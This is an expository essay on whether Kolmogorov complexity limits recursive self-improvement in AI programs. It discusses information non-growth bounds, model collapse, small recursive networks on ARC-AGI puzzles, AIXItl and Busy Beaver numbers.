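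In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply the idea of a critical size to language models. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton had two parts, a machine that builds things and a tape that describes the whole automaton. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows how to write a program of this sort, one that obtains its own complete text and computes with it. Zhang and colleagues remark that von Neumann's threshold could be measured with K, as the length of the shortest self-reproducing automaton. That would make the threshold very low, because a program that prints its own text takes only a few lines. They define their own threshold by what a system can do, and don't assume that any such number applies to language models. The system must form a sufficiently complete description of itself, simulate its own operation, and use the result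 to decide what to change. They construct a program with this ability, which they call introspection, and prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models fall short. In a method called Self-Refine, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains run out after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning errors and sometimes make their answers worse. Systems that rewrite the code around a language model still depend on benchmarks that people chose. The first two findings date from 2023 and 2024, so they concern much weaker models than those of 2026. A simpler explanation for them, which Zhang and colleagues also mention, is that the models have no reliable way to check their own answers. Better access to its own description wouldn't raise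 a closed program's K, since the description adds nothing to what the program already contains. It might still help the program make better use of what it has.

Nobody knows how small a self-improving program could be. Mahoney, citing Legg's paper, suggested that the minimum might be the complexity of the underlying hardware or programming language, plus the unknown complexity of a model of the environment. He also wondered whether a simpler program could make up for missing knowledge with brute-force computation.

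### Models trained on their own output

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) applies information non-growth to language models that learn from text generated by earlier models. He relies on the data-processing inequality from Shannon's information theory, which implies that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about whatever produced them. He also uses similar limits that Leonid Levin proved for algorithmic information, the kind that K measures. Zenil concludes that a fixed computation can't create information about an external mechanism.

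He adds a simpler argument about imitation. Suppose a model produces outputs with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R learns to predict those outputs. With unlimited samples, the successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the first model's output, which the successor can't change. D measures how much R differs from Q, and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, and a successor made from limited samples is usually worse. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. Rare outputs missing from a sample are lost for good, and eventually a single output remains.

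Mixing in real-world data changes this. In Zenil's model with unlimited samples, the share of real data can shrink toward zero and the error still disappears, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error remains. An earlier version of the paper included the claim that collapse was inevitable as the share of real data approached zero, but the revised version omits it.

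Zenil says a self-improving system can advance by making new observations, running experiments, or submitting its ideas to an independent check, such as a proof checker, the measured running time of a program, or the rules of a game. He also recommends model synthesis, his term for searching for short programs that could have generated the data and then testing them. In the earlier version, he said that this search escaped the data-processing inequality. In the revised version, he says that it escapes neither the inequality nor Levin's theorem, and that its advantage lies in what a system can discover with limited computation. He illustrates this with a row of 1,024 cells, one of which contains a 1. Someone who sees the whole row learns the position of the 1, which is 10 bits of information, but someone who can inspect only half the cells learns 5.5 bits on average. Inspecting more cells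 reveals more of that information without adding any to the row.

Zenil uses "closed" differently from the non-growth bound. He regards a chess program that learns by playing against itself as open, because its current style of play doesn't determine the rules or who has won. But under the bound, a program is closed if it contains the rules, draws its moves from a pseudo-random generator and receives nothing from outside. Its K can rise by no more than K(t) + c, yet it can go from hopeless play to very strong play, much as AlphaZero did. So the non-growth bound permits a kind of improvement that Zenil also accepts. He doubts whether a system can keep improving its own tests in fields like science, where nobody has fixed the criteria of success in advance. Non-growth doesn't settle that question, and he himself calls the information bound "the floor of the discussion, not its conclusion".

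### What can unfold from a short program

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the non-growth bound permits enormous increases in ability. He imagines a program that defines an artificial biology and runs a tournament among 10^44 simulated organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. After a set number of generations, it prints the winner. The organisms might grow more intricate throughout, and the winner might be superb at whatever the tournament rewards. But the program is a description of the winner, so the winner's K can't exceed the program's length by more than a constant. A few million random changes to the winner would greatly increase its K, but there is no reason to expect them to make the organism any better.

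His larger example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. Life evolves there and develops science, and after an immense time its descendants build a galaxy-spanning civilisation of superintelligent minds. The history of that universe, including every discovery its inhabitants make, has a K of about 400 bits. (To specify the civilisation at one moment, you would also have to state the time.) The human programmer who wrote the 400 bits has a far higher K, because specifying a particular brain takes a great many bits. Few people would conclude that the programmer is more powerful than the civilisation.

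One could object that the civilisation's ability was in the program all along. Mahoney's list of arguments against self-improvement includes the claim that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent, and Yampolskiy gives a similar informal proof. Yudkowsky answers that by this logic Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. A strand of self-replicating RNA in a tidal pool may in some sense contain a whole future ecology, but the ecology can do much more in a given time.

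Another version of the argument for a limit uses the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. A solver that handles every program up to some size must be about that size, for much the same reason that a member of Legg's P_n must have a K of about n. Yudkowsky calls it a non sequitur to conclude that a machine has to take in bits from outside to solve larger cases, because the theorem sets an upper limit on what a machine of a given size can solve and doesn't imply that any machine comes near it. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states, or internal settings, solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states.

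Yudkowsky was probably too pessimistic about which programs exist. A program of roughly n bits can solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits by storing how many of them halt, much as Legg's predictor stores h. But somebody who found the right number for a large n by chance would have no way to recognise it, so his point about real machines still holds.

Observing the world wouldn't help much with this either. A light in the sky could flash the answers to halting problems, but an observer could rely on it only if somebody had built the observer to trust it and the answers happened to be right. In a computable universe, no light would keep giving correct answers. A closed system with unlimited memory can also write out every sequence of experiences it might have within some number of steps, along with its own reaction to each, so having an experience can't teach it any mathematics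 that imagining the experience couldn't. Yudkowsky thinks observation mainly helps a mind learn where in the universe it is.

Yudkowsky does accept, as one limit, that a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to solve the Busy Beaver problem for machines with 100 states. The problem is to find the longest time that a machine with n states can run before it halts, starting from a blank tape. To solve it for 100 states, the mind would have to understand every machine of that size, and some of those machines may produce civilisations as large as its own. He writes that arguments about closed systems show this limit, if they show anything.

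### Opening the system, or speeding it up

Real machines are seldom closed. With an input x, the bound becomes

K(contents after t steps) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + K(t) + c

and K(x) can dwarf everything else. A camera that sends a million bits a second delivers 420 bits, the most that a closed system could gain in 10^120 steps, in less than half a millisecond. Much of the footage is redundant, but its noise alone soon makes up the difference. McCabe considers the whole issue moot for this reason, because the input to any real device is hugely complex. Mahoney himself put the genetic information behind a human brain at about 10^7 bits and the knowledge it can learn at 10^9. On those figures, most of what an educated adult knows must have come from outside the genome.

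A program also needs observation to learn some facts, however much it redesigns itself. If somebody flips a coin and hides it, a program can't work out how it landed by writing a cleverer successor. This is the sound part of atroyn's argument. A closed system is limited in what it can know about the particular world it is in, but it can still improve at reasoning, planning or mathematics.

Random numbers are also outside input, and each random bit can raise K by about one bit. These bits alone carry no information about the world. They become useful when a program tries random changes and keeps those that pass some test. In most such programs, a pseudo-random generator with a short seed works about as well and barely raises K, so the improvement comes mainly from the test.

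A program can also improve without any new bits by writing a faster version of itself. Suppose a program sorts a list of a million names by comparing every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. It could write a successor that splits the list in half, sorts each half by splitting it again in the same way, and then merges the sorted halves, which takes about 20 million comparisons. At a billion comparisons a second, the first version takes more than eight minutes and the second about a fiftieth of a second. Both give the same output for every list, so they have exactly the same K.

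A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* addresses the complaint that a machine can only build machines that it could already simulate. Building them would be pointless with unlimited time, but on real hardware the simulated machine might take centuries to produce an answer that the finished one gives in an afternoon.

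## Why a better program can be shorter than a worse one

atroyn's argument against self-improvement needs the premise that a more intelligent program must have a larger K. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* is mainly an attack on that premise. An ideal Bayesian reasoner begins with a probability for every hypothesis, called its prior, and updates these probabilities by a fixed rule as observations arrive. The prior and the rule settle every prediction the reasoner will ever make, and a prior like Solomonoff's takes only a few lines to define. A flawed reasoner gets some of those predictions wrong. To specify it exactly, you also have to specify which ones it gets wrong and how. If its mistakes follow no pattern, you have to list them, and the list can be as long as you like.

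No computer can run the ideal reasoner, so a real program would also need some way of approximating it, and by Legg's lower bound every short approximation fails on some sequences. But the argument works just as well with a good predictor as with a perfect one. Someone could copy Legg's short, slow predictor and reverse its guesses for a random half of the first million possible inputs. The copy would have a K about a million bits higher, and it would be a worse predictor. (Legg's own scale would rank the two equally, because it ignores any finite number of mistakes.)

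A flawed reasoner can also be very simple. A predictor that always answers 0 has a tiny K and is bad at nearly everything. So you can't tell which of two programs is better by comparing their K.

### A thrown ball and a spoiled program

A commenter on the essay suggests comparing two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. Suppose somebody throws it straight up at 16.2 metres a second. Lunar gravity slows it by 1.62 metres a second every second, so it climbs for ten seconds, reaches 81 metres, and falls for another ten seconds.

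The first program stores the height of the ball at a hundred moments during the climb, one every tenth of a second, as 64-bit numbers. That takes 6,400 bits, plus a few lines of code that draw a straight line from each measurement to the next. The second program stores three 32-bit constants, which are the starting height h, the starting speed v and the strength of gravity g. It computes

height after t seconds = h + vt − ½gt²

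The constants take 96 bits, and the formula fits on one line.

The straight lines are up to 2 millimetres too low between measurements, which hardly matters. But after the last measurement, the first program can only extend its final line. Five seconds after the ball's highest point, it still predicts a height of about 81 metres, when the ball has fallen to 61 metres.

Real measurements also contain errors. If each height is off by about a centimetre at random, the first program repeats all of those errors. Fitting the three constants to all hundred measurements averages most of the errors away, and the resulting heights are typically less than 2 millimetres off over the same stretch.

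These errors account for nearly all of the first program's K. If the measurements were perfect, a short program could compute them from the three constants, and K would be far below 6,400 bits. But the errors are on the order of a centimetre and the instrument records every digit, so roughly 40 of the 64 bits in each number reflect only the error. No formula produces those bits, so K is at least about 4,000 bits.

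Accurate information can be just as useless. The same commenter imagines two projectiles about to collide. One program has data on every atom of the first projectile and none on the second. The other has only the mass, position and velocity of each projectile, which is 14 numbers, or 448 bits at 32 bits per number. A kilogram of iron contains about 10^25 atoms, so the first program is vastly longer, but it can't predict the collision.

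Adding random errors to a correct program makes it both longer and worse. A few lines of code can tell whether a number is prime. If we flip a coin for each of the first million whole numbers, and make the program give the wrong answer wherever the coin lands heads, the new program has to contain the million flips. Anyone with both programs could recover the flips by comparing their answers, so a short version of the new program would provide a short description of a million coin flips, which almost certainly doesn't exist. K, the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers, has therefore grown by about a million bits, and the program now gets about half of those numbers wrong.

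The number of bits needed to describe a program's mistakes depends on their pattern as well as their number. If the program errs on a random 10,000 of the million numbers, listing the mistakes takes about 81,000 bits. If it errs on all of them, a short instruction can replace the list: "give the opposite answer for the first million numbers." A program that is always wrong is therefore about as simple as one that is always right, and K is highest for a program that is wrong half the time at random.

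In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying that swallowing a bucket of random bits would raise your K too. He adds that purposeless changes raise K fastest. If you change a program to meet some standard of what counts as better, you can describe the changes by stating the standard, which is usually short. But random bits raise the K of a program's behaviour only if they affect what the program does. A program that contains a million coin flips and never uses them still computes the same function.

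Bits that no formula produces can also be valuable. A phone directory compressed to a million bits has about the same K as a million coin flips, but a program that contains the directory can do something that no shorter program can. The flawed-reasoner argument shows that extra bits don't necessarily add ability, which is enough to refute atroyn's premise, but it doesn't show how many bits a given ability needs.

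### How rare the shortest programs are

A better program can be shorter than a worse one because hardly any programs are as short as they could be for their level of intelligence. The premise that better programs must be longer probably seems plausible because the minimum size needed to reach a level can't fall as the level rises. But we can use that fact to compare the sizes of two programs only if both are the shortest at their levels.

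Suppose the shortest program that reaches some level of ability has 10,000 bits. You can add a million-bit text to it, along with an instruction to output the text when somebody types a certain password. There are 2^1,000,000 possible texts, and each gives a program with different behaviour but essentially the same ability. Fewer than 2^10,001 programs have 10,000 bits or fewer, so the shortest ones make up less than one in 2^980,000 of the programs at this level with up to about a million bits.

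Engineers don't pick programs at random from this enormous set, but they don't aim for the shortest one either. Since K is uncomputable, they couldn't confirm that they had found it. Evolution also doesn't select for short descriptions.

Some commenters on the essay think atroyn meant only programs of minimal size. Even such a program could write a slightly more complex one, because the non-growth bound includes a constant.

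Another commenter asked why the minimal predictor couldn't improve itself while working out its answer. It might write a better predictor, which writes a better one, and so on, until the last one supplies the prediction. K depends only on the final predictions, so these intermediate steps wouldn't affect it, though anyone who watched the program run would probably call the process recursive self-improvement.

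A much weaker claim than atroyn's still holds. If a closed program is already the shortest at its level, it can't write a program for any level where the shortest program is longer than itself by more than the constant. One commenter doubted that even the successor of the first self-improving AI would be the shortest program at its level.

Even a minimal program could write something far longer than itself, because the non-growth bound limits the K of the output, not its length. A slow program of 10,000 bits could compute a billion answers in advance and print a new program that contains them all. The new program would be billions of bits long, but its K would be low because the short program generates it. It could answer at once, so on a fixed computing budget it might do much better than the short one.

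### How a language can force programs to be long

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. By the invariance theorem, the shortest programs for a task in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the task. The difference can be much larger if one of the languages is restricted. For example, printing "yes" a million times takes one line in a language with loops but a million print instructions in a language without them.

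In *On the Size of Machines* (1967), Manuel Blum proved that the difference in length can exceed any limit you choose. His theorem covers languages in which every program is certain to finish, such as one where the number of repetitions of every loop must be fixed before the loop starts. Such a language is attractive because you can tell from a program's text roughly how long it could take to run. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) explain that a general language can't offer this, because any language that can describe arbitrarily complex computations can also describe endless ones, and no general method can tell the two apart.

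The theorem applies to any increasing function f that a computer can calculate, such as f(n) = 2^n or one that grows far faster. For each such f, there is a number n and a task that has a program of at most n bits in the general language, while every program for that task in the restricted language is longer than f(n) bits.

A diagonal argument much like Legg's proves it:

1. Choose a number n and list all the restricted programs of up to f(n) bits.
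2. Define a new function. For input 1, run the first program on the list with input 1 and add 1 to its answer. For input 2, run the second program with input 2 and add 1 to its answer. Continue to the end of the list, and answer 0 for all larger inputs.
3. This function always gives an answer, because every restricted program finishes. It disagrees with each program on the list for at least one input, so no restricted program of up to f(n) bits computes it.
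4. A longer restricted program can compute it, by storing the finite list of answers in a table.
5. A general program needs only these instructions, an interpreter for the restricted language, a routine for f, and the number n. Everything except n has a fixed length, and n itself takes only about log n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits.

With f(n) = 2^n and n = 10,000, the general program has fewer than 10,000 bits, assuming that its fixed parts fit. The shortest restricted program has more than 2^10,000 bits, a number with over 3,000 digits. Both compute the same function, so the longer program is better only in running time.

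K isn't inflated in this way, because the reference machine is universal, but the sizes people quote for AI systems usually are. A neural network of fixed depth performs the same number of steps on every input and then stops, so it amounts to a program in a restricted language, and its size might be enormously larger than the K of what it computes. However, the functions in the proof are artificial, and the short program for them would take an absurdly long time to run. The theorem doesn't imply that recognising a cat or translating a sentence has a program of a few thousand bits.

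### Small networks on puzzles

A participant in one forum discussion offered AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a real case of a better program with a shorter description, but the comparison isn't fair. AlphaGo plays Go better than almost any human and is surely less complex than a human mind. However, a human mind also talks, cooks and recognises faces, and most of its description concerns things that AlphaGo can't do. A fair comparison for Go alone would be with the part of a player's brain that plays the game, and nobody knows how long a description that part needs. AlphaGo is simpler than a person and also less able on a broad measure such as the Legg-Hutter score, as atroyn would have predicted.

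A better test compares systems that attempt the same task, such as ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by moving every object one square to the right. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right, usually with two attempts.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On one set of puzzles, TRM solved 44.6%, compared with 15.8% for DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and 37.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a set of very hard Sudokus, a version of TRM with 5 million parameters solved 87.4%, and DeepSeek R1 solved none.

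TRM makes up for its small size with repetition. It holds a draft answer and a set of working values. In each cycle, it revises the working values six times and then the answer once, and it runs three cycles in each of up to 16 improvement steps. The same two layers do all of this, so the data pass through the equivalent of up to 672 layers. A network without loops that had separate parameters for each of those layers would be more than 300 times as large. This difference is a modest real example of the inflation in Blum's theorem.

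But the comparison with language models favours TRM in several ways. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it specifically for these puzzles, and it can't do anything else, while DeepSeek R1 can write essays and computer programs. As with AlphaGo and the human mind, the comparison is partly between a specialised system and a general one.

The figure of 7 million also leaves out most of what TRM stores. Training produces a separate list of 512 numbers for every puzzle, and for every rotated or recoloured version of it. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) counted 6.8 million parameters in the network and 448.7 million in these lists. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM the wrong puzzle's label, so that it looked up the wrong list, and its score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest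 that each list works like a stored program for one puzzle, which the small network carries out, though they didn't look inside the network to check. They also found that TRM scored 29.25% with a single run, and that the rest of the 40% came from running 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking the most common answer.

With the lists included, TRM is about 1,500 times smaller than DeepSeek R1, rather than 100,000 times. It is still far smaller and does better on this task, but the size difference is much less striking than the headline figure.

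Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner case in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*. They noticed that TRM's lists waste space, because it learns unrelated lists for a puzzle and its mirror image, which have almost everything in common. Their system, CHARM, stores one list for the puzzle, one for each of the eight ways to turn or reflect a grid, and a few numbers for each colour. It combines these as needed and adds a correction of 32 numbers for each version of the puzzle. With the same network, training data and training schedule, the system with full lists had 463 million parameters and solved 78.5% of ARC-AGI-1, while the version with combined lists had 43 million and solved 80.7%. That gain is small, though larger than the variation between training runs. The harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles give stronger evidence, since the shorter version solved 37.2% of them and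 the longer one 28.2%. As with the parabola and the table of measurements, replacing a long list of separate entries with a rule that covers most of them improved the predictions.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes the smallest network, CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no training in advance. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, searching for the shortest encoding of the given grids. The encoding also generates a grid to fill in the missing one, which becomes the answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while a standard image network also trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%. Some of this performance comes from code that the parameter count omits. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat rotated and recoloured puzzles alike, and built in operations such as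 shifting a grid by one square.

| System | Parameters in the network | Parameters including puzzle lists | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76 thousand | 76 thousand | 20% |
| TRM | 7 million | 455 million | 44.6% |
| CHARM, longest training | 14 million | 44 million | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 671 billion | 15.8% |
| Grok-4 | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% |

The scores in the table don't all come from the same puzzles or the same amount of computing, so only the large differences mean much. Even so, the scores clearly don't follow the systems' sizes, since CHARM outscores a model with nearly 40,000 times as many parameters.

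Large models have improved a lot since then. Liao and Gu mention a language-model system that had already reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, gave 37.6% as the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, and later models have passed it. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. The small networks above turn one grid into another, so they would need to be redesigned before they could attempt such a test.

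### What a parameter count measures

Counting parameters gives only a rough idea of description size. TRM stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, so a Sudoku version with 5 million parameters takes about 161 million bits. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) tests how many of those bits matter. With carefully chosen rounding to 4 bits per parameter, the network solved 74.5% of a sample of Sudokus, compared with 74.6% before. This cuts the description to about 20 million bits, apart from a few constants for the rounding. Cruder rounding to the same 4 bits lowered the score to 6.4%, so the choice of which bits to keep matters a lot.

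K is therefore at most the number of parameters times the bits in each, plus the length of the code that runs the network. It might be far lower. A network with a trillion parameters doesn't necessarily have a larger K than one with a billion, although it very likely does if training has filled both with facts.

Language models have also been getting smaller for a given ability. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) measures this using a model's density, which is the number of parameters a reference series of models would need to match the model's benchmark scores, divided by its actual number of parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among the open models studied, the highest density doubled roughly every three months.

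If that is right, the models of a few years ago were far larger than their abilities required. The trend may partly reflect developers tuning small models for the benchmarks or training them on the output of much larger ones. It also can't continue for long, because five years of doubling every three months would fit the abilities of an 8-billion-parameter model into about 8,000 parameters, too few to store even a small part of the larger model's facts. Nobody knows how far current models are from the minimum size.

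Scaling laws seem to point the other way. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger models predict text better, and that the improvement follows a simple formula:

L(N) ≈ (N₀/N)^0.076

Here L is the model's average loss (a measure of prediction error), N is its number of parameters and N₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%, as long as the model has enough data and training.

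The two laws are compatible because a scaling law compares models of one design, while the densing law compares the best designs of different periods. Zhao and colleagues found both effects in a single system. When they kept TRM's design but shortened each puzzle's list from 512 numbers to 8, the score in a short training run fell from about 50% to 38%. When they changed the design, a much smaller system did better than the original. Restoring the new design's correction to its full 512 numbers seemed to help slightly, raising the score from 80.7% to 81.5%, though they tried this only once.

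Scaling laws also describe parameters that training has set to useful values. Developers pay for a larger model because they expect it to perform better, and they drop designs that don't improve with size. Size and ability are therefore correlated among the models people build, even though nearly all possible long programs are no better than short ones.

With too little data, even this relationship can reverse. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers in TRM while keeping the total computation about the same, the share of Sudokus it solved fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. There were only 1,000 different Sudokus to train on, and the larger network probably had room to memorise their accidental features, much as the table of heights preserved every error of the instrument.

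## Why more hardware adds almost nothing to the description

Two computers of the same design can differ in size by a factor of a billion while their descriptions differ by a few dozen bits. If a machine consists of N identical parts, its description needs only one part, a rule for wiring the parts together, and the number N. In a row of memory cells, for example, the rule might connect each cell to its two neighbours. As the machine grows, only N changes, and N takes at most about

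log N + 2 log log N + 1

bits, with logarithms to base 2. The first term counts the binary digits of N. The others mark where the number ends, by saying how many digits there are. For a billion parts, log N is about 30 and log log N about 5, which makes about 41 bits in all. A billion billion parts take about 73 bits. So a billion times as much hardware adds 32 bits, the length of four typed characters.

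Round numbers can be described in far fewer bits than the formula allows. For 10^100, the formula gives about 350 bits, but the number can be typed in six characters. The description of a design with no fixed memory limit is even shorter, because it doesn't have to state N.

A participant in a forum discussion gave an extreme example. If you can specify a machine with 3^^^3 bits of memory, you need only a few more bits to specify one with 3^^^^3, because the description grows by a single caret. Neither machine would fit in the universe. The carets are a notation for enormous numbers. One caret is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two carets make a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three carets, 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. To get to 3^^^^3, imagine a sequence that starts with 3, in which each later term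 is a tower of 3s whose height is the previous term. The second term is 3^^3 and the third is 3^^^3. The number 3^^^^3 is the term whose *position* in the sequence is 3^^^3.

More hardware does make the description much longer if the parts differ. If each of a billion parts has its own arbitrary 32-bit setting, the description has to list 32 billion bits. Irregular wiring adds about as much. If a wire runs from each part to another part chosen at random, each wire takes about 30 bits to describe, and the whole diagram takes about 30 billion. An empty one-terabyte disk takes hardly more bits to describe than an empty one-gigabyte disk, but a terabyte of photographs can add up to 8 trillion bits. Brains and trained networks mostly need long descriptions, because learning sets their connections one by one.

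Extra parts also don't help a program that never uses them. A program that sorts a thousand names gains nothing from a trillion spare memory cells. The argument from hardware therefore works only if some short programs keep getting better as their computers get more hardware.

### Short programs that can use any amount of hardware

The simplest of these is an exhaustive search. You write a test that scores programs for intelligence, run every program up to some length for a fixed number of steps, and keep the one that scores best. Another forum participant offered this as a proof that general AI has a very low K. Someone objected that the Legg-Hutter score is uncomputable, so no program could use it as the test. The reply was that a computable version existed, which scores agents on randomly generated programs, and that its developer had tried it on several learning algorithms and on people.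 The objector also pointed out that the test has to reward whatever we want the winner to do. If human values are complicated, writing them into the test could take many bits.

Hutter developed an agent of this kind, now known as AIXItl, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is a computable version of his agent AIXI, which no computer can run. AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor from predicting to acting. Like that predictor, it favours short programs, but it uses them to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

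AIXItl relies on the assumption that some program of at most l bits, using at most t steps per action, behaves intelligently enough. Hutter regards this as the basic assumption of the field of AI. Nobody needs to know which program it is, because before each action AIXItl runs all programs of up to l bits for t steps each and acts on the best output. This takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. Recognising the best output is the difficult part, because each program rates its own proposal and a bad program could win every time by rating itself too highly. AIXItl therefore accepts only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overrate themselves, so it can miss a good program that has no such proof.

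AIXItl's code stays the same whatever l and t are. If l is a billion and t is a billion billion, stating them adds about 114 bits. The resulting agent is a few pages of code, yet it does at least as well as any program of up to 125 megabytes that passes the proof test. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a better agent must have a longer description. But AIXItl is far too slow to use. Even with l = 100 and t = a billion, a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

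Salamon and colleagues mention another short algorithm of Hutter's, which searches for fast programs. On any problem in a well-defined class, it takes at most about five times the best running time anyone could prove for that class, plus a fixed start-up time. The start-up time hardly matters on big enough problems, but they call it impractically large.

### How small the smallest program gets

Salamon claimed that k(x, y), the smallest description size for ability x on computing budget y, becomes "pretty small" as y grows without limit. In 2010 she asked forum readers for a numerical estimate of how small.

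One reader thought that AIXItl would fit on a page. Another suggested about 300 lines, plus the definitions of common mathematical operations in the reference language. At 40 characters a line, 300 lines is roughly 100,000 bits. A third pointed out that MC-AIXI, a working program based on the same theory, compiles to 3 megabytes, or about 24 million bits. Nearly all of that is libraries for fast arithmetic.

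The last figure doesn't bound the limit Salamon asked about, because MC-AIXI is a much weaker agent than AIXItl. The reader who supplied it had tried the program and found that it could pick out only the simplest patterns in carefully prepared toy problems. He doubted that a hundred years of Moore's law would enable it to tell two faces apart in photographs. (If computers double in speed every two years, they become about 10^15 times faster in a century.)

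MC-AIXI's author, who then joined the discussion, thought that a century of faster computers would significantly improve even the existing version, but he agreed about the photographs. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, MC-AIXI considers only a restricted set of simple models, and more computing power doesn't add new kinds of model to the set. If the data don't have the simple structure it looks for, it does little better than learning by rote. He expected the next version to have about three times as many lines of source code and still handle only toy problems, though more interesting ones.

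A short program can stop improving long before it has used all its hardware. Salamon's limit applies to the best program of each length, and the programs known to approach it use exhaustive search.

### The no-free-lunch objection

The participant who objected to exhaustive search also thought it too good to be true because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. On this argument, a designer would have to build in facts about the particular environment, which would make the description longer.

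Suppose a program has to sort pictures into two classes after seeing some correctly labelled examples. If every way of labelling the pictures is equally likely, the examples contain no information about the other pictures, and any method gets half of those wrong on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* how strange this assumption is. Someone who made it about the colour of the sky would, after a thousand years of blue skies, still think green as likely as blue tomorrow.

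They replace it with Solomonoff's assumption that simple problems are more likely than complex ones, and prove that some method then does better than chance. The method in their proof guesses that the other pictures belong to class 1 if all the examples do, and its whole advantage comes from this case. They call the result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best method would do well without good examples to learn from.

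Still, this is enough to answer the objection about length. A preference for simple explanations takes few bits to state and doesn't include details of any particular environment. The agent can learn those details from what it observes. But the preference helps only in a world that has patterns. Salamon and colleagues conclude from the same theorems that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity. They leave open how much of human success comes from a general ability to learn and how much from evolution adapting us to our surroundings.

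### Computing budgets that have no short name

Under Legg's lower bound, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n needs about n bits, however much hardware it has. This seems to contradict the argument above, which suggests that a short program with a vast N could do the same job. The two are consistent because some values of N take many bits to specify.

Suppose you want to know which programs of up to n bits eventually halt. You could run them all for T steps and assume that any still running will run forever. This works if T is at least as long as the longest run of any of these programs that halts. But every T that large has a K of at least n − O(log n):

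1. Run every program of up to n bits for T steps. None of the programs still running will ever halt, so you now have a complete list of what these programs print.
2. Take the first string, in order of length, that is missing from the list. No program of up to n bits prints it, so its K is greater than n.
3. You found this string using only T, n and a fixed routine of c bits, so its K is at most K(T) + K(n) + c.

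Putting these together gives

K(T) > n − K(n) − c

and K(n) is on the order of log n. For n = 10,000, K(n) is at most about 22 bits, so T takes nearly 10,000 bits to name. You can't save bits by rounding T up to some convenient larger number, because the proof covers every number that is large enough.

The running time of the slowest halting program can always be described in about n bits, though, because the program is itself such a description. Aaronson notes in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that someone who had this program could use it to determine whether any other program of its size halts, but would first have to wait for it to finish. The number h stored in Legg's long predictor contains much the same kind of information.

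Time limits that grow with the data don't avoid the problem. Legg's short predictor allows a number of steps that doubles with each new symbol. If a different schedule of time limits let it learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the schedule and the predictor's fixed code would together describe a member of P_n, so by Legg's bound the schedule would take about n bits to describe.

The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives an idea of how much computing a short description can name. BB(n) stands for its solution for Turing machines with n states and two symbols, the longest run that halts. Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, a preprint, describes Busy Beaver functions as roughly the inverse of K. With his way of encoding Turing machines, the known values and bounds are:

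| States | Bits to describe the machine | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 | 40 | 107 |
| 5 | 50 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 60 | more than 3^^^3 |
| 7 | 70 | more than 3^^^^3 |

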